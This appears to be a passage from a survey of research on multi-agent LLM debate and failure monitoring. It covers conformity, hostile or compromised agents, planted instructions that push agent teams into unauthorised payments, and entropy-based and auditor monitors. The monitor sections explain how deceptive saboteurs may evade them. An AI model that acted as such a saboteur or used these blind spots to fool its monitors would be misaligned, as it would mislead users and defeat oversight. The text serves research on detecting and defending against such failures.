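Real agents often keep their first answer throughout a debate. Qian had teams of two or three agents debate 50 opinion questions, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. The agents used GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Depending on the team, agents ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

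How much the agents said they agreed with each other varied far more than their answers did. When Qian told them to look for common ground, they reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies. When they were told to test the other side's position, they reported it in 10% to 19%. A separate model that read the replies mostly confirmed these labels, so the agents did argue more when told to test a position, but they kept their answers. Counting how often agents say they agree is therefore a poor way to track whether an error is spreading.

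One possible reason is that the agents agreed from the start and had nothing to change. To test this, Qian secretly instructed one agent to oppose the other's main point. The other agent changed its option in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. The opposition did lower Qwen3.8-27B's rating of its earlier statement, which averaged 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 6.8 after neutral filler text. Inkling's rating barely changed.

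Averaging predicts a different result. An agent that has to pick one option can't move a third of the way towards another, and it may become less sure of its reasons without switching. Agents that did switch mostly did so because they conceded. When an agent reported strong agreement after its partner had pushed back, it changed its option in all 35 cases with usable answers in the teams with only GPT-5.6 models, and in 55% of cases in the mixed teams.

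### What changes an agent's mind

An agent may also change its answer simply because it gets the same question again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the influence of other agents by running every debate twice. In the second run, called reflection, the same agents answered the same questions for as many rounds but saw only their own earlier answers. Each team had three copies of one small model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B), and the 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgement and whether to refuse a request.

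The experimenters then looked at cases where an agent changed its answer. They interrupted the agent after it had read the others' messages but before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to answer at once. On Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the new answer in 65.4% of the changes during debate, compared with 22.3% during reflection. The figures for Llama were 52.4% during debate and 35.4% during reflection, and those for Gemma were 48.5% and 12.6%.

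In about half or more of the cases where an agent changed its mind, it wrote its reasoning after making the choice that the reasoning appears to justify. The transcript of a debate is therefore an unreliable guide to why an agent changed its mind, though the agent may still have processed the other agents' arguments while reading them.

In one of two controls on Qwen, inserting neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap between debate and reflection intact. In the other, inserting the model's reasoning about a different question shrank the gap from 43 points to 5. This second control is hard to interpret because the gap shrank mostly through a rise in the reflection figure, to 48%.

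Batra and colleagues measured how much each part of a message changed the odds that the agent reading it would choose the other agent's answer over its own. On Qwen, the other agents' answers alone typically multiplied these odds by 1.8, and their reasoning without the final answer line multiplied them by 3.7. On Gemma, the reasoning also had more influence than the answers. The two parts are probably not fully separate, because the reasoning often reveals the answer before the final line.

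The stated source of a message also affected the odds in favour of the text. The table shows the typical multiplier for each change in the description, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary member of the public to a professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| From a poor track record to a strong one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
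| From another agent's answer to the reader's own earlier answer | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

A track record had more influence than a title in all three models, and a professor with a poor record persuaded less than a source with no description. This ordering is sensible if the record is true, but a faulty agent could claim a good record for itself, so the harness should supply the record from measured results. The last row shows that agents favour text they believe is their own, which helps explain why many of them keep their answers.

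Batra and colleagues also traced the influence inside the models by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier text. This removed all of the effect of the other agents' messages in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% in Qwen, which also carries information forward in another way. A monitor that inspects only attention would therefore miss part of the influence in models like Qwen.

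### More agreement on wrong answers

Debate made the teams slightly more accurate and considerably more unanimous. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen and Gemma compared with a vote on the first answers. The 0.5-point gain on Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with reflection, debate increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama.

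These comparisons include only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer. Without that restriction, debate appears to gain about three points over the vote, because unreadable answers count as wrong and are more common among the first answers than after debate. Some of the benefit of debate reported in other studies may likewise come from agents fixing the format of their answers.

When three agents initially split two to one and later all agreed, they settled on the majority's original answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Wrong majorities usually prevailed too. On Qwen, teams that started with a wrong majority ended up unanimous on the same wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% in reflection.

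After twelve rounds of debate, between 94% and 99% of the teams that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% in reflection. The effective number of voters among three debating agents was then little more than one. Because almost every long debate ends in agreement, an observer can infer very little from the agreement about whether the answer is right. A split among the agents' first answers is more useful, because the team can send the disputed questions to a person or a stronger model.

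This convergence looks very different from Qian's results, even though Batra and colleagues also asked moral and political questions. On those questions, debate raised the share of unanimous teams by 34 to 37 percentage points with Qwen3.5-9B. Batra and colleagues' models were smaller than Qian's, which may have made them easier to persuade. Their agents also saw each other's final answers in every round, while Qian's agents saw the initial answers and after that only the replies.

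### Correct answers that agents abandon

Mixing strong and weak models adds the risk that a strong model will give up a correct answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two-round debates among three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and the still weaker Mistral-7B. The table shows how much debate changed majority-vote accuracy, in percentage points, for five of their ten teams.

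| Team | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Debate lowered accuracy in all ten teams on common sense, seven on general knowledge and four on school mathematics. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, because each figure comes from five samples of 100 questions. The pattern across tests is more convincing than the individual changes. It makes sense that debate lowered accuracy in the fewest teams on mathematics, because its answers are easier to check.

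More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The fewer other agents shared a correct answer, the more likely an agent was to abandon it. Wynn and colleagues see this as a sign of conformity, the tendency to adopt an answer because others hold it. Uncertainty could produce the same pattern, since on hard questions an agent is probably less sure of a correct answer and more likely to be the only one giving it.

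Following the majority can be reasonable. In the earlier example of three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time, an agent alone against the other two is right only 20% of the time, so it should switch. But if every agent reasons this way, the debate reproduces the result of the first vote while using more computation. Debate improves on the vote only if agents switch more readily when the argument against them is good than when it is bad.

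Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents care about the truth by telling them that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. The instruction did not make agents noticeably less likely to abandon correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned them more often. Such an instruction does not help much if agents can't tell which argument is right.

### The case for debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that debate's failures come from how people usually set it up. In a competitive debate, two agents defend opposite answers before a judge. If an agent would defend its answer whether or not it was right, its doing so gives the judge no information. Chen and colleagues prove that competition alone therefore does not guarantee any improvement over what the judge already knows. In a debate that aims for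 consensus, agents have an incentive to drop their disagreements, including ones that would have changed the decision.

Their alternative is a collaborative debate. Each agent adds evidence the other missed, concedes correct points, looks for weaknesses in its own case and states how confident it is. The agents support their claims with quotations, which the system checks word for word against the source. If the two agents start with the same answer, they skip the debate.

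Chen and colleagues tested the three designs mainly on finding errors in text written by GPT-4. The table shows average scores over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair was also the judge.

| Pair | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
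| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate did best of the three designs for every pair, and it beat the stronger model alone for two pairs. It also beat repeated sampling from one model with about the same number of tokens, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The models had different weaknesses, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. A judge that always picked the right side when two models disagreed would have cut errors by 18% to 77%, depending on the models and the task.

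The gains are modest compared with that potential, and the second row shows that a much weaker partner can still make a strong model worse. Results on other tasks were mixed. On school mathematics, collaborative debate between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did no better than Qwen alone. On harder competition problems, the pair's best score was 20%, against 13% for Qwen alone, a difference of two problems out of 30. The pair complied with almost none of the harmful requests it was given, while Qwen alone complied with 15% to 32%. That score doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, which a more cautious pair might also make.

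This defence of debate is compatible with Choi and colleagues' theorem. Their agents were usually copies of one model given the same question, and the theorem assumes that agents only count answers. Chen and colleagues' agents ran on different models and had to produce evidence that a program could partly check, which gives true claims an advantage. Qian also recommends giving agents different information or tools, because agents with the same context rarely have anything new to share.

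However, Chen and colleagues tested only debaters that tried to help. A hostile agent could ignore the instruction to cooperate, and a check on quotations would catch invented quotations but not real ones used misleadingly.

### Hostile members in a debate

An early test suggested that debate was very fragile against hostile members. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put one persuasive adversary into debates among three agents. The adversary lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points, according to *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which later measured a wider range of attacks.

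Liu and colleagues used five agents and an orchestrator, a separate agent that hands out the task, reads the final reports and decides. In the main test, the agents ran on GPT-4o and answered 100 factual questions. One hostile agent turned 15% of the otherwise correct results into wrong ones. Two hostile agents backing the same wrong answer turned 17%, and three turned 28%. Three hostile agents that each chose its own wrong answer turned only 11%.

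These percentages are imprecise because they correspond to between 6 and 15 questions out of about 53. A single hostile agent has nobody to coordinate with, so both kinds of attack should do about the same damage, yet one test gave 15% and the other 8%. That gap gives an idea of the noise.

At most 3.3% of the honest agents that were right at the start switched to a wrong answer during the debate, so most of the damage must have come from the orchestrator's decision, not from persuasion among the agents. In one case, two honest agents correctly named *Avatar* as the highest-grossing film, while three hostile ones named *Avengers: Endgame*. After reading these reports, the honest agents called the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous. The orchestrator then chose the false answer and cited the majority.

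Even so, the orchestrator did far better than a majority vote would have. Three of five agents backing the same wrong answer would always win a vote, but here they succeeded on only 28% of the questions. An agent that weighs the evidence can resist a false majority, as long as it isn't compromised itself. When Liu and colleagues made the orchestrator hostile, every result was wrong, which fits the earlier findings on faulty managers.

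Better models reduced the damage. When three hostile agents backed the same answer, the share of correct results that turned wrong fell from 28% with GPT-4o to 7% with GPT-5 and 3% with GPT-6 Astra. Varying the number of debate rounds from one to three made little difference.

Debate offered less protection when agents could take actions as well as answer questions. In a second set of tests, agents worked with files, email and bank accounts, and some of the material contained planted instructions. Teams read or changed something without permission 1.2 to 3 times as often as a single agent, depending on the aim of the attack. This is partly because a run counts as a failure if any agent does this, and five agents have five chances to do so.

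The agents also persuaded one another. In one task, the user wanted only a change of address, but a planted note led the agents to read an unrelated bill. A single agent working alone read the bill but only updated the address. In the team, two of the five agents first recommended paying the bill, and after one round of debate all five recommended it. The orchestrator then paid it. A harness that blocks any payment outside the task would have prevented the payment, whatever the agents agreed on.

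Some unauthorised actions in these tests were harmless. On the factual questions, the orchestrator sometimes saved its answer to a file nobody had asked for, which also counted as a violation.

### When to overturn a majority

Since debate tends to strengthen the first majority, a team may want to detect when the minority is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this in debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of debate, the agents were split two against one on 686 of 1,754 questions. The lone agent was right in 175 of these, or about one in four. Always trusting the minority would therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but perfectly identifying those 175 cases would raise it from 74.3% to 84.3%.

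For each split, the method takes 22 measurements from the debate, including how often agents changed their answers, whether the lone agent kept its position in every round and introduced new arguments, and how much agreement each side's reasoning received from the others. GPT-4o also scores the reasoning on both sides without knowing the right answer. A classifier made of many small decision trees, trained on earlier debates with known answers, uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the minority is right. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the minority's answer replaces the majority's.

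The method overturned 48 majority answers, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, for a net gain of 30 questions. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points. It did best on school mathematics, where all 11 reversals were correct. The most useful measurements were the counts of agreement with each side. Without GPT-4o's scores, the method still raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

The real gain is probably smaller than 1.7 points. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of six tests, using the same predictions they report results on. With one threshold for all tests, the gain was 1.1 points, and they also picked that threshold after seeing the results. The classifier's probabilities seem too high. Switching to the minority's answer should raise accuracy whenever that answer has a probability above 0.5 of being right, but the method gained accuracy only with a threshold above 0.6, and the best single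 threshold was 0.81.

He and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to read the debates and choose the answers itself. It overturned 70 wrong majorities but also 94 correct ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. They attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. Another likely reason is that the classifier acted only when its estimate was high, while GPT-4o had no such threshold. A judge that overturned a majority only when its confidence was high might have done better.

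He and colleagues did not test the method with a hostile member. A lone saboteur in a team of three will often be the minority, and it may well hold its position in every round and keep bringing new arguments. These are some of the signs that the classifier associates with a correct minority. In six of the nine wrong reversals, an honest but mistaken agent had already misled the classifier by behaving this way.

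## Warning signs in a single agent's behaviour

The previous section's method for overturning majorities works only after a debate ends. A monitor that checks each agent as it works could warn the team earlier, before a wrong claim reaches the others or an agent does something irreversible, such as sending a payment. Some monitors measure how uncertain the model is about its next choice, and others check the agent's writing for mistakes.

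### Entropy of the next choice

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At the point where an agent names its choice, these probabilities show how close the decision was, even if the finished sentence sounds certain. Entropy condenses them into one number:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the options. The quantity −log₂ *p* is an option's surprise, measured in bits. An option with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprise, with each option weighted by its probability.

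Suppose an agent has to accuse one of two suspects. If the model gives 97% to suspect 4 and 3% to suspect 7, the surprises are 0.044 and 5.06 bits. The entropy is 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06, or 0.19 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, and ten equally likely suspects give 3.3 bits. In all three cases the agent may write "The culprit is suspect 4", so a teammate who reads the message can't tell how uncertain the agent was.

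Two other measures, varentropy and kurtosis, describe the shape of the distribution. Varentropy is the variance of the surprise. It is zero for the even split, where both options are equally surprising, and 0.73 for the 97/3 split. Kurtosis measures how much of that variance comes from rare, very surprising options.

### A monitor that restarts the conversation

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) used these measures to predict when a team was about to fail. Their main test is WhoDunitEnv, a detective game modelled on *Guess Who*. In the two-agent version, the Accuser knows what the culprit looks like but nothing about the ten suspects, while Intel has a description of every suspect but doesn't know which one is the culprit. The Accuser asks questions until it names a suspect or the team's 31 turns run out. In a second version, every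 agent can see all 20 suspects and holds a few clues about the culprit. Any agent may end the game with an accusation, so one confused agent can lose the game for everyone.

At every turn, the monitor works through these steps:

1. It finds each place in the agent's reasoning and chosen action where the agent named a suspect, and reads the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens there.
2. It calculates the entropy, varentropy and kurtosis at each place and keeps the highest value of each.
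3. A small classifier combines one or more of these values with the turn count and estimates the probability that the team will win.
4. If the estimate is below a threshold, the harness clears the conversation and restarts the game, up to a limit of one or two resets.

The classifier is a polynomial ridge regression, which fits a curve to the results of past games while keeping its coefficients small. Barbi and colleagues trained it on 210 games and used another 90 to choose the features, the degree of the polynomial and the threshold. These choices differed between models. For the Accuser, the best monitor used varentropy and a threshold of 0.51 with Qwen-2.5-72B, but entropy and a threshold of 0.37 with GPT-4o. A team that changes its model would probably have to retrain the monitor.

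The table gives the share of 180 test games that the two-agent teams won, averaged over three or four runs. The random monitor could also reset the game once, but it ignored what the agents wrote.

| Model | No reset | Random, one reset | Monitor, one reset | Monitor, two resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 59.8% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
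| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% | 69.2% |

Resets raise a team's win rate only if the monitor picks games that the team is more likely than usual to lose. Suppose a team wins 60% of its games. Restarting games at random leaves the rate at 60%, because the new games go no better than the old ones. A perfect monitor would restart only the 40% that the team was going to lose. The team would then win 60% of those, for a total of 84%. The real monitor was well short of perfect, but it clearly did better than chance. Extra playing time doesn't explain the gain, since games with Qwen averaged 32 turns under the single-reset monitor and 34 under the random one.

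The largest gain in this game, 17.4 points, came from Llama with two resets and 14 suspects, using a monitor trained on games with ten suspects. In the version where every agent can accuse, one reset added only 4 to 7 points and a second added nothing. With Qwen, random resets alone produced more than half of that gain.

In the other environment, GovSim, agents fish from a shared stock. After each round the remaining fish double in number, up to the starting level, and the agents discuss their plans. Each agent wants a large catch, but the group fails if the stock runs down before 12 rounds have passed. The monitor reads the probabilities wherever an agent mentions an amount of fish. Nobody can put caught fish back, so a reset only makes the agents repeat their last discussion.

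With Qwen-1.5-110B, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds rose from 35% to 55%, the 20-point gain that Barbi and colleagues report in their summary. But that is 11 groups out of 20 instead of 7, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 20 points. GPT-4o's groups always survived, and the monitor raised their fishing efficiency from 69% to 76%. Without a comparison to random resets, it is hard to say how much the timing of the reset mattered in GovSim.

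Barbi and colleagues also changed parts of the method, using Qwen in the two-agent game. The team won 69.3% of games with the classifier that ranked second on the validation games, almost as many as with the best one. With the worst classifier, it won 62.0%, no better than with random resets. When the harness kept the conversation and only made the flagged agent redo its step, the team won 56.6%, slightly less than with no monitor.

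That last result makes sense if the agent that hesitates is often not the one that made the mistake. In a sample of 50 alarms with Llama, 48% came after false information had entered the conversation. If Intel has wrongly said that suspect 4 wears a black hat, the Accuser may hesitate because the descriptions no longer fit together. Asking the Accuser again leaves the false statement in place. In another 28%, an agent kept asking about the same suspect, lost track of its role or forgot something it had learned. Barbi and colleagues found no specific problem in the remaining 24%.

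### Confident errors

In 20% of games, the team lost without the monitor raising an alarm. Unmonitored teams lost about 40% of their games, so the monitor missed roughly half of the losses.

Entropy depends on how the probabilities are spread, not on which option is most likely. An agent that puts 97% on the wrong suspect has the same entropy, 0.19 bits, as one that puts 97% on the right suspect. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about what to write next, not about what is true. An agent that has read a false notice in its standing instructions, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, may repeat it with low entropy.

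The same problem applies to deliberate deception. A saboteur told to accuse suspect 4 whatever the evidence has an easy choice, so its entropy could be lower than an honest agent's. Barbi and colleagues call the agents that their monitor detects "rogue", but these agents were ordinary models that had become confused, not hostile ones. The results show only that this kind of confusion is often detectable.

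### Uncertainty that does not survive a message

Even an honest agent's uncertainty may be lost when it passes on its answer. Suppose a subagent assigns a probability of 55% to 1912 and 45% to 1921 as the year of an event, an entropy of 0.99 bits. It replies "1912", and the orchestrator, which reads only that reply, copies "1912" into its own answer with a probability close to 1. A monitor on the orchestrator registers high confidence, although the answer is little better than a guess.

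When one agent relays another's claim, the first agent's uncertainty can be lost. Emde and colleagues (2026) call this vanishing uncertainty in *Lost in Communication*. They had an orchestrator relay a subagent's reply and applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents. They tested three open-weight models on recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed. To catch a doubtful claim, a monitor therefore has to measure uncertainty in the agent that first makes it, not only in the agent that writes the final answer.

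*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the loss of information about an agent's uncertainty to the message format. An agent may consider several search queries or interpretations but has to choose one to send, so very different states of belief can produce the same message, and the recipient cannot tell them apart. The paper proposes sending a measure of uncertainty with each message so that the recipient knows when to ask for clarification or check the claim.

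Stating doubt in words is unreliable because the wording can change as agents pass the message on. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed ten texts through chains of 100 agents, with 100 chains per text, and scored how assertive the wording was from 0 to 10. The original texts ranged from 2.4 to 7.2, but all of them drifted towards about 4.4, so the final wording was a poor guide to how sure the original author had been. Few teams pass a message on 100 times, and much of the original difference in assertiveness may survive a short chain.

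Numbers can convey uncertainty better than words if they are accurate. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), agents that worked together on mazes did better when they exchanged calibrated probabilities than when they exchanged only their chosen actions. An agent's probabilities are calibrated if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Biased probabilities could remove the advantage. Correcting the stated probabilities improved results for every model tested.

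*DebUnc*, by Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, calculates each debater's uncertainty instead of relying on the agent's own statement of it. The system then either writes the uncertainty into the prompt or adjusts the other models' attention to that debater's message. This makes it harder for an agent to gain influence by claiming certainty, as Lee and colleagues' adversary did, but a confidently wrong agent would still receive a low uncertainty score.

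### Auditing a run as it unfolds

Another kind of monitor checks whether the agents' messages and actions are right. In principle, it can catch a confident error because it doesn't depend on the agent showing hesitation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model to do this after every step. This auditor reads the run so far and has no information about later steps or whether the final answer will be right. It outputs "continue" if it finds no decisive error yet, or "alarm", which stops the run and names the step and the agent at fault.

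The auditor's target is the decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues define formally. Let *t*₀, *t*₁ and so on be the steps of a failed run, and let Ω be 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. In slightly simplified notation, the decisive step is

*k*(decisive) = min { *k* : Ω(*t*₀, …, *t*ₖ₋₁, *c*, *r*) = 1 for some *c* and *r* },

where *c* is a correct replacement for step *k* and *r* is a continuation that the team could produce from there.

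Taken literally, this formula doesn't require step *k* to contain a mistake. On any task the team can solve, a good first step followed by a lucky continuation leads to success, so the formula would usually pick the first step, even if it contained no mistake. Zhang and colleagues add in their explanation that the decisive step is an error the team can't recover from, and their labelling procedure explicitly checks for an error.

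In one of their examples, a team had to find the location of the hotel and casino where Bill Cosby recorded his third album. The manager made a sensible plan and sent the question to a search agent, which found the right hotel but returned its name, the Flamingo, instead of its location. The manager then gave "Flamingo Hotel" as the final answer. The search agent's reply was the decisive error, and an alarm at that point would have left time to ask again.

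### How the training data got their labels

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,272 runs on mathematics, programming and research tasks, with agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. They counted 1,158 runs as successful because they reached the right answer without any tool errors and GPT-5.4 rated every step as on track.

The 1,114 failed runs came from two sources. For the first, the researchers replaced one step of a successful run with a faulty one and kept the result if the team then failed, so they knew which step was decisive. This method produced all 247 failed programming runs and 333 of the 397 failed mathematics runs.

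The second source was natural failures, which supplied 322 of the 470 failed research runs. For these runs, GPT-5.4 read the whole run along with the correct answer. Five separate calls suggested candidate steps, and three more checked each candidate. A check passed if the step existed, contained a substantial error, caused the failure and was the earliest step to do so. The researchers kept a label if at least two of the three checks passed.

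These votes all came from one model, so they are less independent than votes from eight separate judges would be. The correct answer helped GPT-5.4 considerably, but it doesn't establish which step was decisive. Experienced engineers often disagreed about this in the study described in the first section.

The auditor is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained in two stages. The first stage used pairs of partial runs that differed by one step. One run stopped just before the decisive error, so the correct verdict was to continue, and the other included the error, so the correct verdict was to raise an alarm. The second stage rewarded the model for giving the correct verdict, naming a step close to the decisive error and naming the right agent. Training in a single stage with rewards alone tended to fail because the model learned to answer "continue" every time.

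### Fewer false alarms, but more missed failures

Zhang and colleagues tested the auditor on 332 runs excluded from the training data, 163 of which were failures. Their main score combines the share of failures in which the auditor identified the exact step with the share of its alarms that identified it correctly. The trained auditor scored 66.4 out of 100, compared with 46.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the other models, and 21.1 for Qwen2.5-7B without the special training. The counts below are calculated from the reported scores and rates.

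| Auditor | Failed runs: exact step named | Failed runs: wrong step named | Failed runs: no alarm | Successful runs: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 97 of 163 | 28 | 38 | 4 of 169 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 of 163 | 54 | 21 | 73 of 169 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 of 163 | 82 | 19 | 145 of 169 |

The trained auditor's main advantage is that it rarely interrupts a good run, though it missed more failures than the two larger models. Whether false alarms or missed failures matter more depends on how often the team fails. At these rates, if 50 out of 1,000 runs fail, AgentForesight would raise about 38 correct alarms and 23 false ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise about 44 correct alarms and 410 false ones, and people would soon stop reading its alarms.

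The false alarm rate would probably be higher in ordinary use, because the successful runs in the test had passed a strict filter, while real teams often make a mistake and then correct it. Three of the four false alarms came from mathematics runs in which a verifying agent contradicted itself and then reached the right answer.

The auditor scored 77 on mathematics and 79 on programming, where most of the errors were injected, but only 49 on research tasks, where most were natural. Its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 42 on the research tasks, was also much smaller there. One would expect this pattern if injected errors are easier to spot, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

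Another limitation is that the score measures how well an auditor finds the source of a failure, but not how much time its alarm leaves to prevent one. An alarm may name an earlier step, so an auditor can get full marks for catching an error at step 3 even if it notices the error only after step 9.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a monitor that raised an alarm when the wording of a step was unusually improbable, but it scored only 14.1. The probabilities came from Qwen2.5-7B, while the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The monitor therefore measured how improbable the text was under a different model, not how uncertain the agent was, so the result is not a fair test of entropy as a signal.

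### Assigning blame after the run

The usual alternative to watching for warning signs is to look for the cause after a run has failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard test for this, Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from the logs of 127 agent teams. Each annotation gives the responsible agent, the decisive step and a plain-language explanation of what went wrong.

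A judge that examines a failed run after it ends can see the consequences of every step. It can also use search methods such as deciding which half of the log contains the error, then halving again until one step remains. A live auditor can't search this way because the later steps haven't happened yet. Unlike a judge that is given only failed runs, it must also decide whether there is any error at all, so it can raise false alarms.

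In practice, diagnosing a failed run is quite different from judging whether a run has failed. Zhang and colleagues adapted AgentDebug, a method for diagnosing failed runs, so that it could also judge a run to be sound. Using Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 9.6 on their test, even though it could read each run to the end. They attribute the low score to the method's built-in assumption that every run has failed.

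AgentForesight also tests its own auditor step by step on the Who&When logs. The auditor named the exact step in 57.7% of cases and the right agent in 73.1%, compared with 38.1% and 66.7% for GPT-4.1. However, the models' percentages fit different totals, which suggests that each counts only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. If so, the auditor found the exact step 15 times in 26 alarms, GPT-4.1 found it 16 times in 42, and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B found it 15 times in 41. Training therefore seems to have made the auditor more selective on unfamiliar teams without helping it find more errors.

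A diagnosis made after a run can't save that run, but it can improve the next one, for instance by showing that the same agent keeps dropping a requirement. It also uses less computation, because it may need only one reading of the log, while the live auditor makes a call at every step. Each call takes about a second with AgentForesight on a data-centre chip and about 26 seconds with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a delay that would slow most teams considerably.

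### Monitors that share the agents' weaknesses

A monitor that is itself a language model can fail in the same ways as the agents it watches. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this could lead to a regress, in which each monitor needs its own monitor. They argue that the main challenge is making the monitor's failures independent of the agents'.

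The monitor's independence matters because a monitor that shares an agent's misreading will miss the errors it causes. Suppose 10% of an agent's steps contain an error and the monitor misses 20% of errors at random. Then 2% of all steps contain an error that the monitor misses. If half of the errors instead come from a misreading that the monitor shares, it misses all of those and still misses 20% of the rest. The share of steps with a missed error then rises to 6%.

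Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, with the randomness setting at zero where possible. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The study did not test monitors, but its results suggest that a monitor built on such a model might flag a message on one reading but not on the next. Asking the monitor how sure it is may not help much. On GAIA, the harder benchmark, which tests general assistants, newer models' stated confidence was no better than older models' at separating successes from failures.

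Using a different model for the monitor should help, but only partly, because models from different companies also share many errors. Zhang and colleagues argue for a separate auditor, saying that an agent that reviews its own reasoning keeps the same blind spots. As evidence, they note that Reflexion, a self-review method, scored 23.4 on their test. But they ran it on Qwen2.5-7B while the agents used GPT-5.4-mini, so no model was reviewing its own work. The comparison therefore shows the value of special training more than that of independence.

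A monitor can be a small neural network instead of a language model. *LumiMAS* trains one, an autoencoder, to compress and then reconstruct the records of normal runs. The records include how long each agent took, how many tokens and tools it used, and a numerical representation of what it wrote. When the network reconstructs a new run badly, the run is unusual and the system raises an alarm. This can reveal an agent that is stuck in a loop or has strayed from its task. It is less suited to catching a fluent wrong answer that resembles normal output, and the developers acknowledge that the system is not designed mainly for failures of verification. After raising an alarm, the system still relies on language-model agents to classify the problem and find its source.

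Fixed rules are even more independent, though Rabanser and colleagues point out that they cover few unforeseen failures. In one of Zhang and colleagues' programming runs, the test tool reported that all tests had passed, but the testing agent then declared that the program had failed. A few lines of code comparing the agent's verdict with the tool's output would catch that contradiction every time, but would not detect tests that checked the wrong thing.

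## Warning signs in the pattern of agreement across the group

A monitor that measures one agent's uncertainty can easily miss errors that the agent makes confidently. The agent's teammates may still give a different answer, and this disagreement can warn of an error. An observer can see it without access to any agent's token probabilities. A sudden end to disagreement can also be a warning, because agents often conform before anyone has checked which answer is right.

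### The entropy of a team's answers

The entropy formula from the previous section also works for a team if *p* is the share of agents giving each answer. Suppose five agents split three to two. The surprises of the two answers are 0.737 and 1.322 bits, so the answer entropy is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or 0.97 bits. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 bits, five different answers give 2.32 bits, and a unanimous team gives 0 bits.

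Answer entropy measures how much the agents' answers differ, not how sure each agent is. If five agents each put 55% on 1912 and 45% on 1921, all five may answer "1912", which gives an answer entropy of 0 even though every agent was nearly undecided. Token-level entropy, which measures how unsure an agent is about each token it writes, can also be informative. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) found in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* that large differences in token-level entropy between agents in the first round predicted failure in teams of small Qwen3 models.

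An entropy of zero means only that the agents agree, possibly on a wrong answer. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* calls this state diversity collapse. In the study, six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions and exchanged their answers for five rounds.

| Condition | Answer entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 98.6% |
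| Two compromised agents making matching false claims | 0.28 | 90.3% |
| One compromised agent | 0.62 | 78.1% |
| Corrupted fact-checker | 0.70 | 75.0% |

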